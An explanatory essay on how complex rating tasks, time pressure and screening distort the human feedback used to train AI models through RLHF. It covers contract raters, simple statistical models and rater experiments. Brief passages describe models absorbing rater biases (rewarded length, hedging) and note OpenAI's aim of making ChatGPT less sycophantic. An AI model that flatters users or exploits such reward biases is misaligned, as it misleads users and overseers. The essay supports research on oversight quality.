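# When oversight mechanisms are too complex for the people meant to use them

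## How difficulty changes who takes part and what their answers show

Companies that build AI models pay people to compare the models' answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give an example of a comparison on which people split. A user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One answer listed factors to consider, beginning with style, in 356 words. The other essentially said, in 53 words, that the choice depends on personal preference. The example comes from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons in which four people read each pair of answers, picked the one they preferred or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant.

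A person who scores or compares AI outputs in this way is a rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler"). The rater's job is simple to describe, but raters may still have to decide whether to choose the output they would want themselves or the one most users would want, and whether to reward a list of factors as thorough or penalize it as padding. Two raters with identical tastes can decide these points differently and submit opposite answers.

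An oversight mechanism is a procedure designed so that people's judgments steer, check or correct an AI system or the organisation running it. For example, people may compare answers, judge debates between AI systems, trade in markets whose forecasts decide between policies (futarchy), vote on rules, or approve an AI agent's next action. Each mechanism delivers a signal, which is the information about people's judgments or preferences that reaches whoever acts on it.

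Developers usually use raters' comparisons to change a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) describes in four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters rank several outputs. If more than one rater has ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then train a separate reward model to predict how well any given output would score with the raters. Finally, they adjust the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores far more outputs than any rater reads, so a habit that raters share can spread well beyond the examples they saw. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation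 and evaluation.

### Difficult rules and difficult content

Procedural difficulty is difficulty in understanding the rules, question, screen or incentives of a mechanism. The question alone can cause a lot of difficulty. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 raters in five countries were told to follow their own opinion. In many other "preference" projects, raters are meant to apply an outside rubric, so a rater who moves between the two kinds of project may need to judge the same pair of answers differently. Coyne points out that a question can also ask whether an output fits company policy, whether most people would find it offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it at all. A sensible person could answer each of these questions differently.

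Material difficulty is difficulty in understanding the content to be judged, such as a long answer, a legal claim or a piece of code. A rater may understand that the task is to pick the more accurate of two answers about contract law but not know which one is more accurate. This rater needs expertise, time or a way to look things up, and clearer instructions will not help.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make a similar distinction after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They trace bad labels to five sources: rater error, ambiguous instructions, items that do not contain enough information, subjectivity, and raters from the wrong population (for example, an AI system answering a question meant for people). These categories are close to procedural and material difficulty but do not match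 them. Even a perfect reader cannot determine the answer from an ambiguous instruction, but raters who manage to follow a difficult one can. Similarly, no expert can label an item that lacks the necessary information, but an expert can often label one that is too hard for a layperson.

Both kinds of difficulty add to cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory. Psychologists who follow John Sweller's cognitive load theory distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) uses this distinction to design a deliberately taxing dialogue. Material difficulty mostly adds intrinsic load. Procedural difficulty often adds extraneous load, but some voting rules are complicated even on a well-designed screen.

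People with too much information to process tend to "satisfice", meaning they settle for an answer good enough to finish the task instead of working out their best one, according to research summarised in *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had seen annotators do this, judging a text's sentiment from its keywords instead of reading it carefully. Rules and content also compete for the same working memory, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests that this is why some participants failed to apply a comparison rule they had just learned.

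A satisficing rater's answer looks like any other in the data. How such answers affect the signal depends on whether they scatter or lean in one direction, and on how many people give up before answering.

### When people guess

Suppose 70% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, but only half of the raters understand the task and the rest pick at random. Those who understand contribute 35 percentage points to A's score and the guessers contribute 25, so A scores 60%.

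More generally, let c be the share of raters who understand and p the share of them who prefer A. A's expected score is

cp + (1 − c)/2 = 1/2 + c(p − 1/2).

Guessing leaves A on the correct side of 50% and shrinks its lead by the factor c, here from 20 points to 10.

A smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. With n independent answers and a score near one half, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its random error) is about 1/(2√n). An analyst who wants the lead to be at least two standard errors needs c(p − 1/2) ≥ 1/√n, which gives

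n ≥ 1 / [c²(p − 1/2)²].

If everyone understands, 25 answers are enough. If half do, it takes 100, and if a tenth do, 2,500. The number of answers grows with 1/c². (The exact ratio between the first two cases is a little above four, because a score of 60% has a slightly larger standard error than one of 70%.)

The same rule is familiar from field trials, where people who never take up a programme dilute its measured effect. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie calculates that if nobody in the control group receives the programme, a trial with 50% take-up needs four times the sample required at full take-up, and a trial with 10% take-up needs a hundred times.

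Paying for more answers can correct random error, and a better way of combining the answers can reduce how many are needed. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, study a crowd in which a share q of workers, the "hammers", always answer correctly and the rest, the "spammers", answer at random. A plain majority vote needs on the order of 1/q² answers per task. Their algorithm needs only on the order of 1/q, because it compares workers' answers to the same tasks and gives less weight to workers who often disagree with the others. The method suits questions that have a correct answer. On matters of taste, it would have trouble telling someone who is guessing from someone with unusual tastes.

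Confused answers may also lean in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters judged content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent raters did. Averaging over more of the less consistent raters would preserve this leniency.

### When people misread the task in the same way

Now suppose the half who do not understand the task think it is about thoroughness, so they pick B, the longer answer, 80% of the time. A gets 35 percentage points from those who understand and 10 from the others, for a total of 45%. B now has the majority, although 70% of people still prefer A.

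Collecting more answers does not correct this. With 100 answers, a score of 45% is about one standard error from an even split, and a careful analyst would call the question open. With 10,000, it is ten standard errors away, and the analyst would confidently report that people prefer B. On these numbers, A loses its majority once misreaders exceed 40% of raters, so the result can flip even when fewer than half of them are confused.

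The method of Karger and colleagues cannot correct the result either, because it assumes that the average worker is right more often than wrong, and here average accuracy is 45%. They mention that the assumption can be made true by defining the right answer as whatever most of the crowd agrees on. That is reasonable for labelling pictures, but when workers misread the instructions, it would make B the right answer and hide the problem.

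Project managers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, but it can mislead them. If everybody understands the task, two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If everybody misreads it in the way just described, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the worse data would look better. Harvey and colleagues make the general point that annotators can agree with one another while all misinterpreting the concept. Asking the same person twice will not reveal the misreading either, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent.

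Length is a realistic choice for the example. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Features the survey never asked about, including length, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the seven qualities did. Satisficing could be one cause, since a rater can see at a glance which answer is longer but has to work to find out which is more accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the answers raters choose, and that training with RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew of this kind.

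But some people who reward length do want longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that participants gave length less weight in their ratings if their written comments asked for shorter answers, and more weight if they asked for more detail. To that extent the ratings reflect what people want, which makes the bias hard to remove afterwards. In one experiment cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of suppressing the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to want the longer answer.

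### When some people never finish

The previous examples assumed that everyone answers. Now suppose that an organisation consults the public on a proposed rule, using a long form full of legal terms, and that some people don't finish it. The public consists of two groups of equal size. The rule is supported by 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, so true support is 55%. The form is finished by 60% of the first group and 20% of the second.

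Suppose an organisation uses a form to survey two groups of equal size, with 70% of the first group and 40% of the second in favour, so that true support is 55%. Of every 100 people in each group, 60 respond in the first, 42 of them in favour, and 20 respond in the second, 8 of them in favour. Support among respondents is therefore 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Every respondent understood the question and answered honestly. The error of 7.5 points is a selection effect, which arises because people who take part differ from those who do not. A selection effect can also reverse a result. If support in the second group were 20%, true support would be 45%, but 57.5% of respondents would be in favour.

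Sending the same form to more people reproduces the same error. Weighting can help if the organisation knows the size of each group and which group each respondent belongs to. In this case, counting each answer from the second group three times brings the estimate back to 55%. The correction assumes that the people in the second group who finished the form think like those who gave up. If everyone in that group without legal training gave up, and people with legal training tend to view the rule differently, the weighted figure will also be wrong.

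Designers can also introduce selection deliberately, after collecting the answers. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings for each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the comparison if those three were still more than two points apart. The remaining ratings agree very closely, which they attribute partly to the filtering. They reason that a wide spread means either that the task was too subjective or that some raters missed something important. The filter removes both kinds of disagreement, although only the second involves difficulty.

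Judging a mechanism therefore requires knowing what people must understand to give the answers its designers are counting on, who ends up taking part, and what happens to the answers when someone filters, combines and acts on them. The last question deserves as much attention as the others, because a majority label is the same whether raters split 55–45 or 95–5. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

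### Other causes of low turnout and disagreement

Low turnout may mean that the rules were too hard, but it may equally mean that the pay was poor, that little was at stake, or that nobody had heard of the scheme. In an article for the World Bank, McKenzie mentions a financial education experiment in which only 0.8% of people took up the offer, and notes that take-up in general can depend on factors such as transport distance and whom the staff managed to reach. Low turnout also need not distort the result. If 5% of each group had finished the form about the proposed rule, measured support would still have averaged 55%. In the misreading example, by contrast, every rater answered, yet the majority result was reversed.

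Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. In the samples they examined by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as the length or complexity of the answers, or a prompt that could be read in more than one way. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting rater as careless, but weaker evidence that the raters had understood the answers, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. A rater who chose the longer answer out of a liking for detail would leave the same record as one who chose it because they could not follow either answer.

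Disagreement among raters can have other causes, which makes it harder to interpret. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (its formulation and interface design) and the annotators (their demographics, preferences and errors), and notes that these can interact. Some respondents also have no opinion on the matter, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that a split is noise to average away if the raters stand in for the designers, but may be what the developers need to know if the raters represent the public.

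Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers blamed all low agreement on rater error, rejected the work, and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Where ambiguous instructions had caused the disagreement, new annotators would have had the same trouble.

Changing only the difficulty gives better evidence. The organisation with the long form could send a plain-language version to a randomly chosen half of the public, with the same publicity and deadline. If the plain version raised completion from 20% to 50% in the second group and left it at 60% in the first, the wording would explain much of the gap between the groups, and measured support would fall from 62.5% to about 56%.

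## Contract raters and the guidelines they work from

### Recruitment and unpaid preparation

Large AI companies buy much of their rating work from vendors such as Mercor, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, which recruit the raters, pay them and check their work. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows Katya (a pseudonym), who had lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT. She found Mercor through a LinkedIn post offering copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her CV. Some weeks later, Mercor offered her a place on a project if she signed a contract, accepted a background check and installed monitoring software.

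She joined several hundred people who were writing sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal. Managers spoke only of "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. They paused the project after two days and then cancelled it. Her next contract was to score conversations between a chatbot and real users, on criteria such as whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The onboarding call began 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English, so she had to decide what tone suited a learner whose level and purpose she could only guess.

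This kind of recruitment reaches people who need flexible or immediate work, many of whom are well qualified. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers by the researcher Ter Hoeven, who found many highly educated people in a weak position in the labour market, such as migrants and people caring for relatives. Google's raters were recruited through many subcontractors. Several raters, including an assistant professor of anthropology, told The Christian Science Monitor that recruiters at some 90 such firms misled them about the job.

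Preparation then reduces the number of raters. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who had worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, or for its competitors. Over three months, John, who was about to start a PhD in literature, did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. He once prepared for two hours for a project that never started, and he has since stopped doing the work. Outlier's general manager said that tens of thousands of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year, but the company did not answer the reporters' specific questions.

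When training is unpaid, it is hard to tell whether raters leave because of the pay or because the guidelines are difficult. If the guidelines take twice as long to learn, raters spend twice as many unpaid hours learning them, so a rater who cites pay as the reason for leaving may be leaving because of the guidelines' length.

### Screening for agreement with the researchers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked several answers to the same prompt and wrote their own answers to delicate prompts. They also said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers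 had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and they measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They looked for about 75% agreement on both tasks and an average score of six out of seven for the written answers, but these were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final choice by judgment.

The method became common. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents InstructGPT's filter as a remedy for raters who do not do what the researchers intended, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes keeping only the raters who agree closely with experts.

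On matters of taste, screening by agreement can make unusual preferences look like guessing, as the algorithm of Karger and colleagues can. Suppose a test has 20 pairs of answers. In 10 of them, one answer contains an error, and the researchers choose the correct one. In the other 10, both answers are correct, and the researchers choose the shorter. An applicant who spots every error but always prefers more detail agrees with the researchers on 10 pairs, the same number as an applicant who guesses would on average.

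Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 50 share the researchers' taste, 30 understand the task but prefer detail, and 20 guess. With a cutoff of 15 out of 20, all 50 who share the researchers' taste pass, none of the 30 who prefer detail do, and probably none of the guessers do, since each has about a 2% chance. Although 37.5% of the applicants who understood the task preferred detail, almost none of those hired do. The raters will agree with one another very well, and a reward model fitted to their choices will learn the researchers' taste for short answers as though it were the public's.

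Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that their own screening did less than this. They hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time against 73%. But GPT-3 frequently failed to follow the instruction at all, so a rater's preference for shorter or warmer answers would hardly have affected the result. The researchers write that they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they do not claim to have measured what people in general want.

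### What the guidelines ask

The InstructGPT instructions show how much a "preference" can involve. For the final evaluations, raters had to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and in most cases to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. But they were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. To apply this exception, raters had to estimate the size of both differences and classify the topic. For borderline cases, the instructions told them to use a simpler test and choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This test relies on the rater's own taste instead of OpenAI's order of priorities.

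That order had changed. The same team had to put helpfulness first while producing the training data. The researchers revised the instructions throughout the project, partly because some passages had confused raters or contradicted other passages. They also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate about how somebody might use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions were easier to answer, but they changed what the data measured, since plenty of harmful advice is polite and contains no violence.

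A guideline can also introduce a bias that its writers did not want. The instructions encouraged raters to reward humility about what can be known. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their raters tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, the raters had followed the instruction faithfully, and screening out careless raters would not have helped.

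OpenAI's more recent rating work has a similar structure. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media based partly on leaked documents, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. The summary is useful because it lets a reviewer see when a rater has misread the request, which a preference alone would not show. According to one guide, an excellent response grasps the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". OpenAI also wants the contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, so each has to decide where warmth becomes flattery. They must escalate conversations that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. OpenAI told Cox that it filters out personal details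 beforehand, but it says the filter sometimes removes too much, which could leave a rater judging advice without the facts that prompted it.

Other vendors' guidelines are just as broad. Futurism, citing the magazine *Inc.*, describes safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The document, last updated in July 2024, covered subjects including medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content.

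### Training and time limits

The most detailed figures on how raters cope with such rules come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks between April and July. It received answers from 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them who volunteered. The percentages describe these respondents and cannot stand for the whole workforce, because people with a grievance had more reason to respond and a union has an interest in showing that conditions are poor. The respondents also included content writers and other data workers who do not rate AI outputs.

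The study's best-known figure is that 87% of respondents were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", so "regularly" overstates how often some of them had this problem. Twenty per cent said it happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, while 13% said never. The share who had the problem at least several times a week was 46%, which is still large.

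Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for remaining in good standing completely clear. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of responses they saw each day. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, mentioned a style guide of about 400 rules, which managers were cutting to around 200 because the AI tool did not check every rule.

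Time limits affect raters whether or not they understand the rules. Among the 69% of survey respondents whose employers set an average estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the vendor Telus gave the example of having five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.25, so a rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7.50 an hour, while one who settles for a quick impression keeps the full rate. Outlier's raters told AlgorithmWatch that on some projects, a rater who ran out of time earned nothing for the task.

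These limits also affect which material is judged carefully. More than 60% of the union's respondents said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks because they had too little time, and a third did so frequently every week. These are likely to be the longest tasks. If slow, careful readers skip long answers and quick readers do not, most ratings of long answers will come from people who skimmed them.

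### Google's rule against skipping

A rater can also skip a task because they lack the expertise. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT raters to do this, and GlobalLogic's raters had similar instructions for Google's Gemini until late 2024. A doctor, for example, could skip a question about law, as Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* explains.

In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that contract raters for Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) gives the old and new wording. The new guidelines told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the expertise.

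A legal question used to reach only the raters who thought they could answer it, but under the new rule it reaches everybody. Suppose that answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is polished but wrong. Of 100 raters, 10 know the law, and 90% of them choose A. The other 90 see two confident answers, and 30% of them choose A. A wins with 90% of the vote if only the knowledgeable raters take the task, but loses with 36% if everyone does, with 9 votes from the experts and 27 from the rest. The note could prevent this if it stays attached to the rating and somebody uses it to separate the two groups or to count the laypeople's ratings only as judgments of style.

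Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters give useful feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. She added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help Google measure how well its systems work. Her reply has some merit, since a layperson can see that an answer ignored half the question. The old rule also depended on people recognising the limits of their own knowledge, which overconfident people do badly. But the ratings could still mislead Google when used for measurement. If laypeople's overall scores go into the average, Google could conclude that Gemini had become better at law when its answers had only come to sound more like a lawyer's.

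Under the new rule, a rater who could previously skip a question about drug interactions must decide which parts they understand and how much those parts should count towards the score. Google's raters were already working on unfamiliar subjects. In 2023 OSNews quoted a Bloomberg report in which Google contractors described assessing answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise, with as little as three minutes for some tasks. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* also mentions workers with no medical experience who had to review videos of surgery.

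Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic and a union member whose account AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote, said managers told raters who did not know something to ask Gemini and finish in five minutes rather than spend an hour on independent research. This is a poor check when Gemini wrote the answer under review, because the model may repeat the same mistake and the rater will record it as confirmed.

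### Review and removal

Raters at the vendors that supply OpenAI can lose their jobs for using AI in this way. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said vendors had dismissed contractors for using AI, and one contractor shared an apparent termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. A spokesperson for Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. Futurism reports that Mercor had told *The Wall Street Journal* much the same, and that contractors must install time-tracking software. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI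 Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026), which quotes Cox's article.

The people who look for such cheating are contractors too. An internal document that Cox obtained bars these reviewers from using AI, even for grammar or translation, and from running detection software, which it calls unreliable. They look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and work finished very quickly, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a rater what made them suspicious, in case cheats learn to hide it. The secrecy makes sense, but an honest rater who works fast and writes stiffly won't know what to change.

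Review can remove good judgments as well as bad ones. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. The worker said that managers, to avoid the work of an appeal, advised producing more good work to raise the average. Of the union's respondents, 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. Another Outlier worker was suspended for three months before a manager intervened, and the worker concluded that an automatic flag had been the only reason. Raters in this position have a strong incentive to give the answer they think the reviewer expects. The vendor will then see agreement rise even if no one's judgment has improved.

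Undetected AI use has a similar effect. Raters who consult the same assistant inherit its preferences, so their ratings agree more often than independent judgments would. A vendor that screens raters by agreement might even keep them over people who read the answers themselves.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. They wondered how much difference it made, with hundreds of other people rating as well. If a share s of raters always chooses the answer they think worse, and everyone's real preferences follow the same pattern, answer A's expected score is

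(1 − s)p + s(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2).

Each saboteur therefore cancels out one sincere rater and does twice the damage of a guesser. If 70% of sincere raters prefer A, replacing 5% of all raters with saboteurs lowers A's share to 68%, while replacing them with guessers lowers it to 69%. One saboteur changes very little in a large dataset but can reverse the label on a single comparison. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater label most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, so nobody would have outvoted a saboteur.

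### Confusion, boredom and resentment

The difficulty of the work explains little of what these contractors said about themselves. The dismissed contractor told Cox that they "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. The saboteur had at first felt guilty about doing the work at all. A rater has to know which answer is worst to pick it on purpose, so clearer instructions would, if anything, have made the sabotage more accurate.

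Raters have other reasons for resentment. In the union's survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data workers in 2025 and then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay. All this gives such workers less reason to make an effort that nobody can see, though it doesn't show that they rate dishonestly.

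Confusion is a more plausible explanation for the behaviour Lauzon described. Managers recommended Gemini for questions a rater could not answer, so difficult material led raters to use AI, although the five-minute target also left them few alternatives. Similarly, a rater who skips a long legal document may have understood that it would take an hour and that the employer would pay for five minutes. The survey cannot separate these causes, because it asked about training, time and pay in the same workplaces, where all three were often poor. Four contractors who chose to speak to a journalist also cannot represent ten thousand, and people may find it easier to admit that they were bored than that they did not understand the work.

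A vendor could check its own records to see whether raters turn to AI more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, given the same pay and enough time for both. If they do, difficulty is probably part of the reason. If they use it equally often on both, boredom or resentment is the likelier explanation. The vendor could also give a random half of the raters twice as long, with full pay for the extra time, to measure how much of the corner-cutting is due to time pressure. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on question wording and screen design, where they can keep pay the same and change only what the rater has to understand.

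## Experiments on raters comparing two AI outputs

### Two ways to judge the same clip

Two raters who want the same outcome can still disagree about how to compare two outputs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* studies this with a delivery game in which a van moves around a grid. Each move loses 1 point, and hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the game. A coin earns 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 50. The researchers taught participants these values and let them drive the van, then showed them pairs of short clips, usually three moves long, and asked which path they preferred in each pair.

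The participants knew what every event was worth, but most clips ended before the van arrived, so they had to decide how to score an unfinished journey. One way is to add up the points the van earned during the clip. This sum is the clip's partial return, and most RLHF algorithms assume that people compare clips by it. Another way is to ask how far the van's moves damaged its prospects. Regret is the best total the van could have reached from its starting position, minus the best total it can still reach after the moves in the clip. If V*(s) is the best total attainable from position s, and every move has a predictable effect, then

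regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)].

Suppose the destination is six moves to the east. In clip A the van drives three moves east along an empty road. In clip B it drives three moves west and picks up two coins, which it can collect only once.

| | Clip A (east) | Clip B (west) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Best further total | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 9 = 41 |
| Best possible final total | 44 | 40 |
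| Regret | 44 − 44 = 0 | 44 − 40 = 4 |

Partial return favours B and regret favours A. The algorithms also allow for some randomness in people's choices, usually by assuming that a person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's advantage on whichever measure the person uses. A rater who goes by partial return (d = −2) would choose A 12% of the time, and one who goes by regret (d = 4) would do so 98% of the time.

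The algorithm can draw the wrong conclusion when it assumes the wrong measure. If raters choose A because of its low regret, but the algorithm treats their choice as a comparison of points earned, it will infer that coins have negative value because the raters turned down two of them. This happens even though every rater understood the game and answered sincerely.

### Showing the figures, training and rewording

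The researchers tried three ways to make people's choices match one of two measures, partial return or regret. In the first experiment, they showed participants each clip's value on one of the measures without telling them to use it. In the second, they taught participants to work out one of the measures and choose by it. In the third, they changed only the question. The percentages below show how many choices matched the intended measure, first in a control group and then in the group that received the intervention.

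| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, people's choices agreed more often with regret than with partial return, which is the measure most algorithms assume.

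Showing raters the figures had a large effect, but this proves only that people can be influenced. A developer who could calculate the true figures would already know what people value and would not need raters.

Training is more practical. The researchers gave the measures plain names, "score so far" for partial return and "biggest possible final score" for the quantity that decides regret when both clips start in the same place. Participants calculated examples and practised on pairs of clips with feedback. They then each judged 50 pairs, and the question on the screen now included the name of the measure they had learned. The partial-return group answered "can't tell" for only 3 of 500 pairs, against 27 in the control group. Training also roughly doubled the length of the session. Participants did not always believe in the rule they followed. When asked how often they agreed that the path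 with the higher score so far was better, the partial-return group averaged 4.2 out of 7, while the regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule.

The researchers then trained new groups on the van game and had them judge clips from a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and events have different values. Partial-return training still worked. Regret training made no difference, and the researchers suspect that learning a harder calculation and then a second game tired people out. Participants in the regret group found it harder to concentrate than those in the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). There was also little room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time and successful training in the van game had only reached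 75.4%. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

Rewording the question is the easiest intervention. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices about ten points towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider the expected result of each clip. This wording had no significant effect on the intended measure, but it moved choices significantly towards regret, which is a different measure in a game of chance. Evidently, the people who write a question cannot tell how raters will interpret it until they test it.

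These smaller experiments need some caution. The tests treat several hundred answers as independent, although each group had only nine or ten people, so one person with an odd habit can supply about a tenth of a group's data. The researchers also removed anyone who scored badly on a quiz about the game or preferred a path that hit a sheep, so the results describe only people who understood a small grid game. These rules excluded 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment. The rewording groups have nine members because, for one group, the researchers could not find a tenth person who passed before the pool of available participants might have changed.

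### What raters believe about the AI

A rater may also consider whether the AI can do what it seems to be attempting. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If raters prefer it because they overestimate how well the car drives, training will teach a car that drives poorly to take the cliff road.

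They first simulated the problem on a grid with cliffs, using an agent that sometimes moved at random and an artificial rater with a fixed belief about how often it did so. When half of the agent's moves were random, it earned −7.4 on average after learning from a rater who knew this, and −8.5 after learning from one who thought none were. An agent that made no random moves also did worse with a mistaken rater, earning 3.5 with one who expected half its moves to be random and 7.9 with one who knew that none were. But when a tenth of the moves were random, the agent did better with a rater who thought none were than with one who knew the true rate.

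The same researchers then tested whether people's beliefs have any such influence. They assigned each of 259 participants to watch a video of a self-driving car behaving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives. In each pair, one drive saved time but left less room for error, and the other was slower and more cautious.

Participants who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the stronger preference for the cautious drives. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the crash made people warier, the good driving reassured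 them, or both.

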